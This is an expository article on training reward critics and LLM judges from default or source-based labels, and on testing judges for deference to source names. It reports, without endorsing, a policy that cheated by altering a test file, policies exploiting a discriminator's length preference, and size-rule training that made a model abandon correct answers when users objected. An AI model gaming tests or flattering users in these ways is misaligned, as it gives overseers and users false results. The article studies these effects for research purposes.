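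VARL's discriminator trains only on outputs that pass, because the verifier removes failures. The default label therefore no longer has to indicate correctness, only that passing outputs are better when they resemble the demonstrations. This can still penalise good work. A programmer might welcome a complete rewrite that runs faster, but the discriminator would give it a low score if humans rarely make such rewrites.

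The arithmetic task shows how imitation can reduce cheating. The model could get the reward by altering the test file instead of solving the puzzle, and 10 percent of the demonstrations contained this cheat. Suppose half of the policy's passing outputs cheat. By the density-ratio formula for a discriminator, a cheating output gets D = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one gets 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Cheating therefore gets a lower score as it becomes more common. This fits the training run, where cheating rose around step 30 and then fell almost to zero.

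The same formula predicts that a perfect discriminator would stop discouraging cheating once the policy's cheating rate reached 10 percent, the rate in the demonstrations. The final rate was only about 1 percent, perhaps because the discriminator never learned to recognise the few cheating demonstrations. Damani and colleagues don't claim that the method will always prevent cheating.

### Labels that put both sources on both sides

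Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) reject the plain split between expert and policy because it encourages a critic to learn style instead of the quality of reasoning. They support this point by citing *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), which used the plain split to train a student model on a teacher's answers and reported performance close to the teacher's.

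Their method, R-AIRL, labels complete solutions, including the reasoning:

- **Positive examples** are the expert's solutions and any policy solution whose final answer matches the expert's.
- **Negative examples** are policy solutions with a different final answer, and expert solutions into which the researchers have inserted errors. In arithmetic, for instance, they change a number or turn a plus into a minus.

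Suppose the critic trains on 100 expert solutions, 100 corrupted copies of them and 100 policy solutions, of which 60 reach the expert's answer. A critic that recognises only the source can label at most 160 of the 300 correctly, or 53 percent. Under the plain split, the same critic would label every solution correctly. The new labels reward a critic for reading the steps, because the expert's style appears equally often under both labels.

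Fanconi and colleagues tested the labels with a 3B model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with human-written solutions. The last column shows the chance that the critic scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Labels | Policy's accuracy | Correct solution scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Without answer matching | 31% | 62% |
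| With answer matching | 56% | 77% |
| With answer matching and all corruptions | 56% | 85% |

The correlation between the critic's reward and correctness rose from 0.18 without answer matching to 0.47 with it, and to 0.54 with the corruptions added.

The main experiments covered three models and three datasets. The critic worked best when it scored only the end of a solution, and this version beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine model-dataset combinations. With the 7B Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, it reached 85.8 percent accuracy, compared with 70.1 percent for fine-tuning. Training with a critic that scored every token reached only 38.4 percent, which Fanconi and colleagues attribute to noisier rewards.

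They describe the labels as verifier-free, but in school mathematics, comparing a final answer with the expert's is the same as checking it against an answer key. A reward that only checked the final answer beat the end-of-solution critic in all nine combinations. The learned critic can still score solutions to new questions for which nobody has an answer. However, matching answers wouldn't help train a critic for poems or essays, which have no final answer to compare.

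### Why the results differ

Used on its own, the expert default improved correctness in RARO but not in Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing test. The critics in the two studies differed in several ways.

| | RARO | Damani and colleagues' discriminator | R-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the label | Source | Source | Answer matching and inserted errors |
| What the critic reads | Final answers | A whole program | Reasoning and final answer |
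| Compares two answers | Yes | No | No |
| Reasons before its verdict | Yes | No | No |
| Policy became more accurate without a verifier | Yes | No | Yes, in most tests |

What the critic reads may matter most. RARO's mathematics critic sees two short expressions, such as π and a different multiple of π. These contain almost no style, so correctness is the best clue to which one the expert wrote, and the critic must learn mathematics to recognise the source. A program contains easier clues, such as the size of the edit, and a full written solution contains even more.

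Damani and colleagues saw this with stories. A discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. When the discriminator read only summaries of each story's plot, style and tone, training was steadier and the stories won more often.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), researchers trained a discriminator on the length and topics of 4,000 demonstrations, then froze it while the policy trained against it. The discriminator gave longer responses higher scores, and the policy's response lengths moved far from the expert's. By the end, the discriminator scored the expert above the policy only 9 percent of the time in one setting and 6 percent in the other. It had been trained to favour the expert, but it favoured the policy because it had learned a length cue that the policy could exaggerate.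 Retraining the discriminator along with the policy kept the lengths much closer to the expert's.

The difficulty of checking an answer also matters. Checking a Countdown answer takes only a little arithmetic, and in one published example RARO's critic calculates that one expression equals 24 and the other 87. On DeepMath, the critic may have to solve the whole problem. With 1.5B models, RARO achieved 94 percent of the verifier's gain on Countdown but only 55 percent on DeepMath. Judging a bug fix can require tracing a program through many test cases, which is hard for a classifier that gives its verdict without reasoning first.

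RARO's ablations suggest that reasoning and direct comparison help, and the bug-fixing discriminator had neither. R-AIRL's critic also had neither, but it learned to favour correct solutions once the labels no longer depended on the source. So a critic can apparently work without reasoning or comparison if the labels are good enough. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) changes the critic's task instead. Its discriminator writes a brief analysis of each slice of a solution and then judges whether the reasoning is sound.

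None of these studies swapped the critics between tasks. Giving the bug-fixing policy a critic that reasons and compares pairs would show whether the critic's design or the task caused the failure.

### What the critics learned to judge

A policy can improve under a poor critic if the critic's errors are scattered, so a more accurate policy doesn't prove that its critic judges well. Conversely, in R-AIRL's test of labels, the corruptions made the critic better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the policy's accuracy stayed at 56 percent.

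The best evidence about RARO's critic comes from tournaments among the policy's own answers. The policy answers a question 16 times, and the critic compares the answers in pairs until one is left. Since every answer comes from the same policy, the critic can't choose between them by recognising the source. Cai and colleagues also ran the tournament with the untrained models.

| DeepMath accuracy | Untrained, one answer | Untrained, tournament | RARO, one answer | RARO, tournament |
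|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 29.6% | 26.9% | 41.6% | 53.6% |
| 3B | 39.4% | 49.7% | 47.5% | 57.9% |
| 7B | 44.2% | 50.8% | 57.8% | 68.4% |

RARO's critic clearly picks correct answers more often than chance, but it's less clear how much of this ability came from training. If the untrained models judged their own tournaments, the 3B model could pick answers about as well before training as after, with gains of 10.3 and 10.4 points. Only the 1.5B model shows a large difference.

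The critic was much less useful for poetry. In the 7B tournaments, the win rate against published poems stayed at 25.0 percent, and GPT-5's average score rose only from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. In one example, the critic writes several paragraphs about memory and mourning, then picks a poem without giving a clear reason. Cai and colleagues also report that rewards swung up and down during poetry training, and that a critic may prefer very different answers at different stages.

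Even in mathematics, the critic often failed to tell correct answers from wrong ones. It came to call a tie in about 70 percent of its outputs. If that rate held in the 1.5B DeepMath runs, where the policy was right on about 41 percent of test questions, then at least 29 of every 100 pairs were probably ties between a correct answer and a wrong one. The policy received the same 0.6 reward for those wrong answers as for correct answers that tied.

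R-AIRL's critic was also useful for choosing among the policy's own solutions. Picking the highest-scored of 16 was more accurate than picking at random in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points. With more samples, a majority vote weighted by the critic's scores worked best. Fanconi and colleagues also changed a number or an operation in correct solutions and found that the critic's score often dropped sharply near the change. In the best case, the largest drop was within seven tokens of the error 86.1 percent of the time, compared with about 56 percent by chance. This test resembles the critic's training, though, which included similar inserted errors.

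These tests show some ability to judge answers from a single source, but not what a critic does when the expert's answer is the worse of the two. Poetry comes closest to that case, since GPT-5 preferred the 7B policy's poem to the published one a quarter of the time. On those pairs, RARO's critic would get a reward of 0 for agreeing with GPT-5 and 1 for picking the published poem.

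## Ranking answers by where they came from

The expert default needs a source that is better than the model being trained. Geng and colleagues dropped that requirement, and their results are the strongest case for default labels. They paired answers from two small models, labelled the larger model's answer as better without checking, and used the pairs to improve a third model that was already about as good as the better of the two.

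### The 3B-over-1.5B recipe

Geng and colleagues started from the Tülu 3 recipe. Its developers collected answers from strong models, some with around 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them. For each prompt, they paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. They then used DPO to train an 8B model on these pairs, starting from a version that had learned only by imitating example answers.

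Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B model but took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Generating these answers took about 6 percent of the computation used for the original answers. They tested the results on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, author of the rejected answers | 45.8 |
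| Qwen 2.5 3B, author of the chosen answers | 57.5 |
| The 8B model before preference training | 57.2 |
| After training on 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| After training on the Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |
| After training on the same 3B and 1.5B answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |

The trained model scored about six points higher than the better of its two teachers. Preferring Llama 3.2 3B's answers to Llama 3.2 1B's also raised the average, to 61.1. Preferring Qwen 1.5B's answers to Qwen 0.5B's raised it to 59.3, although the 1.5B model's own score was 11 points below the 8B model's. With a different starting model, OLMo 2 7B, preferring the 3B model's answers to the 1.5B model's worked as well as the original preference data.

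GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5 percent of the pairs, preferring the larger model's answer. Some of the other 19.5 percent may be GPT-4o's mistakes, since Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only around 65 percent of the time. Replacing the size rule with GPT-4o's labels barely changed the average score, but this doesn't show that the trained model learned quality rather than source. The two sets of labels overlap so much that a model that learned only to write like the 3B model would fit either one well.

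### Reversed labels and direct imitation

Geng and colleagues tested whether preference training improves a model regardless of the labels. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B on 50,000 prompts. The 8B model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, it fell to 63.2, so the direction of the preference mattered. The differences are small, however, and this experiment was separate from the 3B-over-1.5B recipe.

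They also tested whether the chosen answers were useful on their own, using an existing preference dataset filtered to answers from models weaker than the Llama models they were training. Fine-tuning the 8B Llama to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same answers paired with the rejected ones raised it to 64.5. The useful information was therefore in the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

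Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen models in every combination to build 21 preference datasets, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The benchmark scores of an 8B model trained on these datasets rose with the average gap in ratings until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Two datasets, which preferred the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B and 14B models, made the 8B model worse than it was before training. The researchers suspect that both answers in these pairs were far better than the 8B model's own, so even if the labels were correct, training it to avoid the rejected answer discouraged good behaviour.

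### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove that this kind of learning can work in logistic regression, a much simpler setting. Each question has a yes-or-no answer and is described by a long list of numbers. A model has one weight for each number and answers yes if the weighted sum is positive. We can picture the weights as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and a perfect model's:

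accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

Suppose a student is 80 percent accurate and its two teachers are 70 and 60 percent accurate. Training makes the stronger teacher's answer more likely and the weaker teacher's less likely, so the two effects cancel when the teachers agree. If the teachers' mistakes are independent, they disagree on 46 of every 100 questions, and the stronger teacher is right on 28 of those 46.

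Averaged over all questions, the student's arrow moves in the direction of the stronger teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's. Each arrow has a part that points towards the perfect model and an error part at right angles to the first part.

| Arrow | Part towards the perfect model | Error part |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 80% accurate | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Stronger teacher, 70% accurate | 0.59 | 0.81 |
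| Weaker teacher, 60% accurate | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Stronger teacher minus weaker teacher | 0.28 | about 1.25 |

Although both teachers are worse than the student, the difference between them points partly towards the perfect model. It has a component of 0.28 in that direction and a larger error component of 1.25. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the teachers' errors add little to the student's own. A short step along this difference therefore improves the student overall.

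Write α₀, α₁ and α₂ for the first column's values for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. Learning succeeds if

(α₁ − α₂)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the error in the teachers' difference lines up with the student's error. The left side is about 0.10 here, and the overlap is close to zero if the errors are unrelated. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of randomly drawn teachers with these accuracies would improve the student.

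The guaranteed improvement is small. If the errors are exactly at right angles, the best possible step in this example raises the student's accuracy from 80 to about 80.2 percent, and a step slightly more than twice as long takes it below 80. The proof therefore explains why a step can be in the right direction, but it doesn't explain a gain as large as the language models' six points.

It also draws the teachers' errors at random. Subtraction removes any error that both teachers share but keeps the tendencies that distinguish a large language model from a small one. These tendencies are systematic, so they may match the student's own weaknesses.

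### From three headings to 81

Geng and colleagues showed how training affects such a habit in a simpler experiment. They counted the bold section headings in answers from Llama 3.2 3B, which averaged 5.9 per answer, and treated more headings as better. They then trained copies of the model on answers with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
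| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

When trained by imitation, the model moved towards three headings, the number in the answers it imitated. When trained on preferences, it turned nearly every word into a heading, because the data ranked three headings above two but included no pair in which an answer was ranked lower for having four headings, or even eighty.

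The experiment supports Geng and colleagues' claim that a model can move beyond both answers in a pair. It also shows that training can exaggerate a trivial difference in the same way as a real improvement. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so training should rarely exaggerate a single habit this much.

### Habits that reveal the larger model

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measured how well such habits predict the labels when the same two models write every pair. If the larger model shows some feature in a share p of its answers and the smaller model in a share q, a judge that looks only at this feature matches the label with probability

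½ + ½ × |p − q|

For example, the larger model might use bullet points in 70 percent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 percent. In 49 percent of pairs, only the larger model's answer has bullet points, and in 9 percent only the smaller one's does. A judge that prefers bullet points has to guess on the remaining 42 percent and gets about half of those right, so it matches 49 + 21 = 70 percent of the labels without reading the content. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower this figure, because the errors follow the same pattern across pairs and don't average out.

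Averages can also hide a cue. If the larger model uses more bullet points than the smaller one in mathematics and fewer in conversation, the differences may cancel out overall, but a judge that can distinguish the topics can still use both.

The larger model's answer was longer in 82 percent of real pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, and in 87 percent of those from Gemma 2 27B and 9B. In a dataset of answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge, the chosen answer was longer only 55 percent of the time. Answers from one pair of OLMo 2 models showed almost no difference in length, so Curci and colleagues gave a simple classifier 11 other formatting features of the pair's answers to school mathematics questions. The classifier scored a randomly picked chosen answer above a randomly picked rejected one 83 percent of the time, and 100 percent of the time for another pair of models.

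They then trained models on both kinds of data. A 1B OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the judge-ranked data and lost 0.1 from data written by single pairs of models. Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse when trained on single-pair data. Yet during training, the models given single-pair data were about 27 percent better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones.

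This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that the size rule matches judge-ranked data, but neither study tried the other's pairs of models. Curci and colleagues changed the answers along with the labels, and they didn't remove the formatting cues to see whether performance recovered. As an indirect test, they used nine models instead of two and ranked them by benchmark score, without a judge. This raised the average gain for three of four trained models, which fits their explanation, but the gains stayed well below those from the judge-ranked data.

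### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used the size rule for both main versions of Olmo 3. For the reasoning version, it paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts. *Olmo 3* explains that there were too few open reasoning models to give a judge a varied pool of answers.

| Training of the 7B reasoning model | Average on ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.3 |
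| Further imitation of Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 72.9 |

Training on the contrast between answers again improved the model, even though training it to imitate answers made it worse. Most of the gain came from mathematics, coding and logic, while the score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. Training with the size rule also helped when the model later went through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. In a single run of each, the average score reached 74.1 with the DPO stage and 71.9 without it.

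For the ordinary chat version, the developers combined size-rule pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and found that the two complemented each other. Their first attempts at judged pairs had failed, probably because nearly all the answers were good. They then included answers from weak models and used the judge's lowest-ranked answer as the rejected one. They also took steps to counter a bias towards long answers.

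As a side effect, the size rule increased sycophancy, which these benchmarks did not detect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" For the 7B chat version of Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12 percent before DPO to 32 percent after. Training on the size-rule pairs alone raised it to 35 percent, and swapping their labels lowered it to 0.6 percent. Pairs judged by GPT-4.1 had less than half the effect of the full dataset.

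The likely cause is that one author, Qwen3 32B, gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as the other, Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76 percent of the variation in the student's rate. This agrees with the earlier result for demonstrators, where the score that best fits the labels is the log of how much more often the favoured source does something.

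The trained model became more compliant, but a reader would find almost no trace of this in the data. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6 percent of the time, so the visible content favoured resisting the user. Removing 60,000 of the most suspicious examples didn't help.

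### Higher scores without a preference for correct answers

Benchmark gains are also weak evidence that a model has learned which answers are right. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first found that the size rule works for mathematical reasoning. An 8B model improved about as much when trained to prefer a 7B model's unchecked answers over a 3B model's as when trained on a much stronger model's answers that a verifier had sorted into right and wrong.

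The researchers then had one 4B model write all the answers and paired them by correctness in four ways, with the preferred answer named first: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong and wrong over right. Training on any of the four kinds raised the 8B model's mathematics score, even when it was trained to prefer wrong answers to right ones. The score rose from 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0 percent, and right over wrong raised it most.

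Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Pairs whose answers differed widely in how well each step followed from the last were among the most useful, and 5,000 such pairs worked about as well as the full 16,500.

The same caution applies to Geng and colleagues' results. Their benchmarks test how well a model answers questions, not whether it prefers the better answer when the smaller model wrote it. A model could score higher by adopting the larger model's habits, since these usually accompany better answers. Geng and colleagues also used DPO to train models that answer questions, rather than training separate judges.

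### Web pages as preference data

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models with a different rule about where text came from. They cut mathematical web text into passages and split each into an opening and a continuation. They ranked each opening's real continuation above continuations from other passages, without checking whether any of them were correct.

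A batch of 32 passages gives 32 openings, each with one favoured continuation and 31 rejected ones, or 992 comparisons. Fan and colleagues added a penalty on large positive or negative scores to the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps noisy labels from producing extreme scores.

This rule avoids the main weakness of the size rule. Every continuation wins with its own opening and loses with the other 31, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising a favoured style and has to judge how well the continuation fits the opening. If it always scores continuation 5 above continuation 9, it will be right for opening 5 and wrong for opening 9. However, a false step in a proof still wins if it appeared on the original web page.

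With only 11 million tokens of text, the method raised a 3B Llama reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by up to 7.7 points. The gain was 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. These gains are over a weak baseline, the same language model with an untrained scoring layer. The trained 3B model scored 36.2, while guessing would score about 25 because most questions ask for the best of four answers. A reward model built on the 7B Qwen 2.5 chat model reached 57.0.

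The gain depended heavily on how hard the rejected continuations were to rule out. When Fan and colleagues split passages only at the ends of sentences, the gain was 0.8 points instead of 7.7. Their way of doing this discarded much of the text, so the passages in a batch tended to come from unrelated pages, and the reward model could reject most continuations by topic alone. When they allowed splits in mid-sentence, many passages came from the same page, and the reward model had to rely on finer details. Larger batches also helped: the gain was 1.0 point with 8 passages and 6.7 with 16.

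Fan and colleagues also used the 7B reward model to train a 3B Llama model by reinforcement learning, which raised the Llama model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 26.8 to 42.0 percent. Two reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs raised it to 41.9 and 43.9 percent. But the 7B model with an untrained scoring layer raised it to 39.9 percent, so the web text accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points gained.

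## How to test whether a judge defers or judges

A judge that never reads the answers can do well on an ordinary accuracy test. If the incumbent's answer is better in 80 percent of pairs, a judge that always picks the incumbent is right 80 percent of the time. Default labels in the test set raise that score. For example, a test set might have 1,000 pairs labeled as in the earlier training example, where the developer checked a random 20 percent and marked the rest "incumbent wins". An upset is a pair in which the challenger's answer is better.

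| Test pairs | Number | Labels matched by always picking the incumbent | Labels matched by always picking the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, incumbent better | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Checked, upset | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Unchecked, incumbent better | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Unchecked, upset | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 (96%) | 840 (84%) |

The perfect judge scores 12 points below the constant one because the test counts its correct verdicts on the 160 unchecked upsets as errors. If upsets make up a share c of all pairs and the developer checks a random share v, the constant judge scores 1 − vc and the perfect judge scores 1 − (1 − v)c. The perfect judge scores higher only when the developer has checked more than half the pairs, however common upsets are.

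Developers use test sets that people have only partly checked. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test set in which people labelled 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match human scores labelled the other 39, so most of the results measure agreement with that model.

### Measures that expose a constant judge

The most direct measure of deference is a judge's accuracy on verified upsets, the pairs in which a check found the challenger better. A judge that always picks the incumbent scores zero on these pairs, but one that always picks the challenger scores 100 percent, so testers also need the judge's accuracy on the pairs the incumbent won. The average of the two figures, called balanced accuracy, is 50 percent for a judge that always picks the same side and 100 percent for a perfect judge.

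Balanced accuracy also remains fairly reliable when the test set contains default labels. In the example, the perfect judge matches all 40 challenger labels and 800 of the 960 incumbent labels, so its balanced accuracy is 92 percent, while the constant judge's is still 50 percent.

Another safeguard is to report the constant judge's score next to the real judges' scores. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) tested whether models can tell if an answer meets each of a user's requirements, and also reported the score of an imaginary annotator who marks every requirement as met.

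Upsets are scarce, which limits how precisely a judge's accuracy on them can be measured. Checking 1,000 random pairs yields about 200 upsets, and if a judge gets half of those right, the standard error of its accuracy is 3.5 percentage points. With the 40 upsets in the example, the standard error is about 8 points.

Verdicts also hide how close a judge came to deciding the other way. The Brier score uses the judge's probabilities instead. Let p be the probability the judge gives to the incumbent's answer being better, and let y be 1 if it is better and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², so lower is better. If we group the pairs by p, the score splits into three parts:

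Brier score = calibration error − resolution + o(1 − o)

Here o is the share of all pairs in which the incumbent is better. Calibration error is the average squared gap between p and the incumbent's actual share of wins in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and o, so it measures how well the judge separates upsets from other pairs. The last part depends only on the test set and equals 0.16 when o is 0.8.

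| Judge, scored on true outcomes | Accuracy on upsets | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the incumbent 80% in every pair | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Gives the incumbent 96% in every pair | 0% | 0.026 | 0 | 0.186 |
| Gives the incumbent 80% in upsets and 100% otherwise | 0% | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.128 |
| Always certain and always right | 100% | 0 | 0.160 | 0 |

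The first judge is perfectly calibrated even though it reads nothing, so good calibration is not evidence of judgment. The third judge is the label predictor that best fits the default labels in the training example. It never picks a challenger, but its resolution is as high as the perfect judge's.

These figures must be computed from true outcomes. If the default labels are used instead, the judge that always gives 96 percent has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.038, while the perfect judge has a Brier score of 0.16.

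### Correcting scores measured on unchecked pairs

Some scores can be corrected without checking more pairs. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive corrections for tests that treat unlabelled cases as negatives. One applies to the AUC, the chance that a judge gives a random upset a higher probability of being an upset than a random pair the incumbent won.

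In the example, 160 of the 960 pairs labelled "incumbent wins" are hidden upsets. Write α for this share, here 0.167. When the test compares a known upset with a random one of those 960 pairs, both are upsets with probability α, and even a perfect judge ranks the known one higher only half the time. The measured AUC is therefore (1 − α) times the true AUC, plus α/2. Solving for the true value gives

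true AUC = (measured AUC − α/2) / (1 − α)

The perfect judge has a measured AUC of 0.917, which the formula corrects to 1. Its measured precision is much further off, at 20 percent instead of 100, because only 40 of the 200 upsets it reports have a matching label.

The AUC correction is the same straight line for every judge, so it never changes which of two judges scores higher. A developer who only wants to choose between them can use the uncorrected AUC. Plain accuracy doesn't have this property, as the reversal from 84 to 96 percent shows. But the AUC measures only how a judge orders examples, so the label predictor also gets a perfect score.

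Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on 12 datasets by hiding known labels. The uncorrected AUC consistently understated true performance. Correcting it with the real value of α worked very well, but using an estimated α could produce a larger error than making no correction. On a banking dataset with a true AUC of 0.884, the average error was 0.042 without correction, 0.007 with the real α, and at least 0.088 with an estimated one. The formulas also assume that the known upsets are a random sample of all upsets, which is false when reviewers open only suspicious pairs.

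### When relying on the source is rational

A judge that misses an upset may simply have made sensible use of the base rate. Let L be the strength of the evidence in the content: how many times more likely that content would be if the challenger's answer were better than if the incumbent's were. Bayes' rule then says

log-odds that the challenger is better = log L + prior log-odds

When the incumbent wins 80 percent of pairs, the prior odds are 4 to 1 against the challenger (log-odds of −1.39). The judge should pick the challenger when the evidence in the content favours it by more than 4 to 1. A judge that took its base rate from the default labels would start from a 96 percent win rate for the incumbent, or 24 to 1 against the challenger, and would need six times as much evidence to pick the challenger.

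| Evidence for the challenger | Chance it is better, starting from 80% | Chance it is better, starting from 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 10 to 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 50 to 1 | 93% | 68% |

Both judges read the content accurately, but they disagree whenever the evidence favors the challenger by between 4 to 1 and 24 to 1. In that range, the first picks the challenger, while the second defers to the incumbent because it uses a wrong base rate. A judge that fits the default labels exactly never picks the challenger.

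The sum is correct only if the base rate fits the case and the judge counts each clue once. A large model may win 95 percent of mathematics pairs and 60 percent of poetry pairs, so one base rate can't fit both. A judge that adds a bonus for the source and another for its typical layout counts the same clue twice. The base rate also stops holding when developers train a model to score well with the judge. That model can learn the usual winner's habits without its accuracy, in which case those habits no longer indicate a better answer.

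Testers can use this account to measure excessive reliance. The tester shows the judge a pair of answers with one attributed to the incumbent, then switches the attribution. If the true base rate is 80 percent, the judge's log-odds should move by 2.77, which is twice the log-odds of 80 percent. If the judge has learned a base rate of 96 percent, they will move by 6.36. If the instructions tell the judge to ignore the source, the correct shift is zero.

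### Changing the source or the content

Testers can change one feature of a pair at a time and see whether the judge's verdict changes. The table is for pairs in which the incumbent's answer was better before the change.

| Change | Judge that reads the content | Judge that follows the name | Judge that follows the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the names on the answers | Same verdict | Reverses | Same verdict |
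| Remove the names | Same verdict | Has to guess | Same verdict |
| Rewrite both answers in one style | Same verdict | Same verdict | Has to guess |
| Plant a serious error in the incumbent's answer | Switches to the challenger | Stays with the incumbent | Stays with the incumbent |

A judge that follows style passes both tests that involve names. This matters for reward models, which usually score answers one at a time and never see a name. Planting errors catches deference to both names and style and makes upsets easy to produce, but an artificial mistake may be easier to spot than a natural one. Rewriting can also add or remove mistakes, so someone has to recheck the answers.

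Testers need to include at least one edit that should change the verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that judges can give the same verdict after irrelevant edits and also miss edits that matter. The paper's own test scores both the judge's verdict and the reason given for it, because a judge can easily flag the right document for the wrong reason.

Some verdicts change by chance when a judge sees the same prompt twice. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) subtract the rate of these chance changes from the rate of changes after an edit. If 20 percent of verdicts change after an edit and 8 percent change on repetition, the excess is 12 percentage points.

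### Experiments that changed the author's name

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 political and social topics. The same four models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings in total. One condition gave no author, and the others named a person, a nationality or a language model, often falsely.

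When no author was named, average agreement with the statements was above 90 percent for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered average agreement for all four models, including by 6.2 points for the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner. On international relations, Deepseek's agreement fell by 24.4 points and Grok 2's by 14.2. Deepseek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to "a person from China". Deepseek's stated reason was that someone from China would be expected to support the One-China principle.

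The text was identical, so the name caused the change. But the models were rating agreement with opinions, which is quite different from choosing the more accurate of two answers.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) put true and false model names on blog posts written by language models. False names moved preferences between posts by up to 50 percentage points, but moved ratings of specific qualities, such as coherence, by at most 12. The name "Claude" generally raised scores, while "Gemini" generally lowered them. These results are hard to interpret because, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out, a judge shown real model names may be favouring itself or responding to a model's reputation.

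A recent test of newer models found much smaller average effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three models to rate the writing in four of his unpublished texts from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for instance from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude", and collected 10,944 ratings. A language model's name in the filename, compared with a human name or no name, changed the average score by −0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol, +0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and −0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon.

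Larger effects on individual texts cancel out in the averages. Claude Sonnet rated an economics exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, but rated a book extract 0.56 points lower. The average difference across all four texts was only −0.10. A tester who reports only the average could miss a judge that defers on some kinds of text and does the opposite on others.

Asking a judge for its reasons doesn't reliably reveal deference. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, followed by those labelled as an ordinary human's, a language model's and an unknown author's. Swapping the "human" and "LLM" labels shifted one judge's verdicts by 22 percent on a creative-writing test. The judges' explanations never mentioned the label, and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

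### Claims of authority and popularity

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. They added a fake citation to an answer, a claim that most people preferred it, or the names of well-known models. They reported how often each judge kept its verdict after these additions and how often it repeated its verdict on an unchanged prompt. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives how much more often, in percentage points, the judge changed its verdict when something was added. This difference is approximate because the citation and majority tests used only some of the pairs.

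| Judge | Fake citation | Claimed majority | Model names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.4 | 21.8 | 4.4 |
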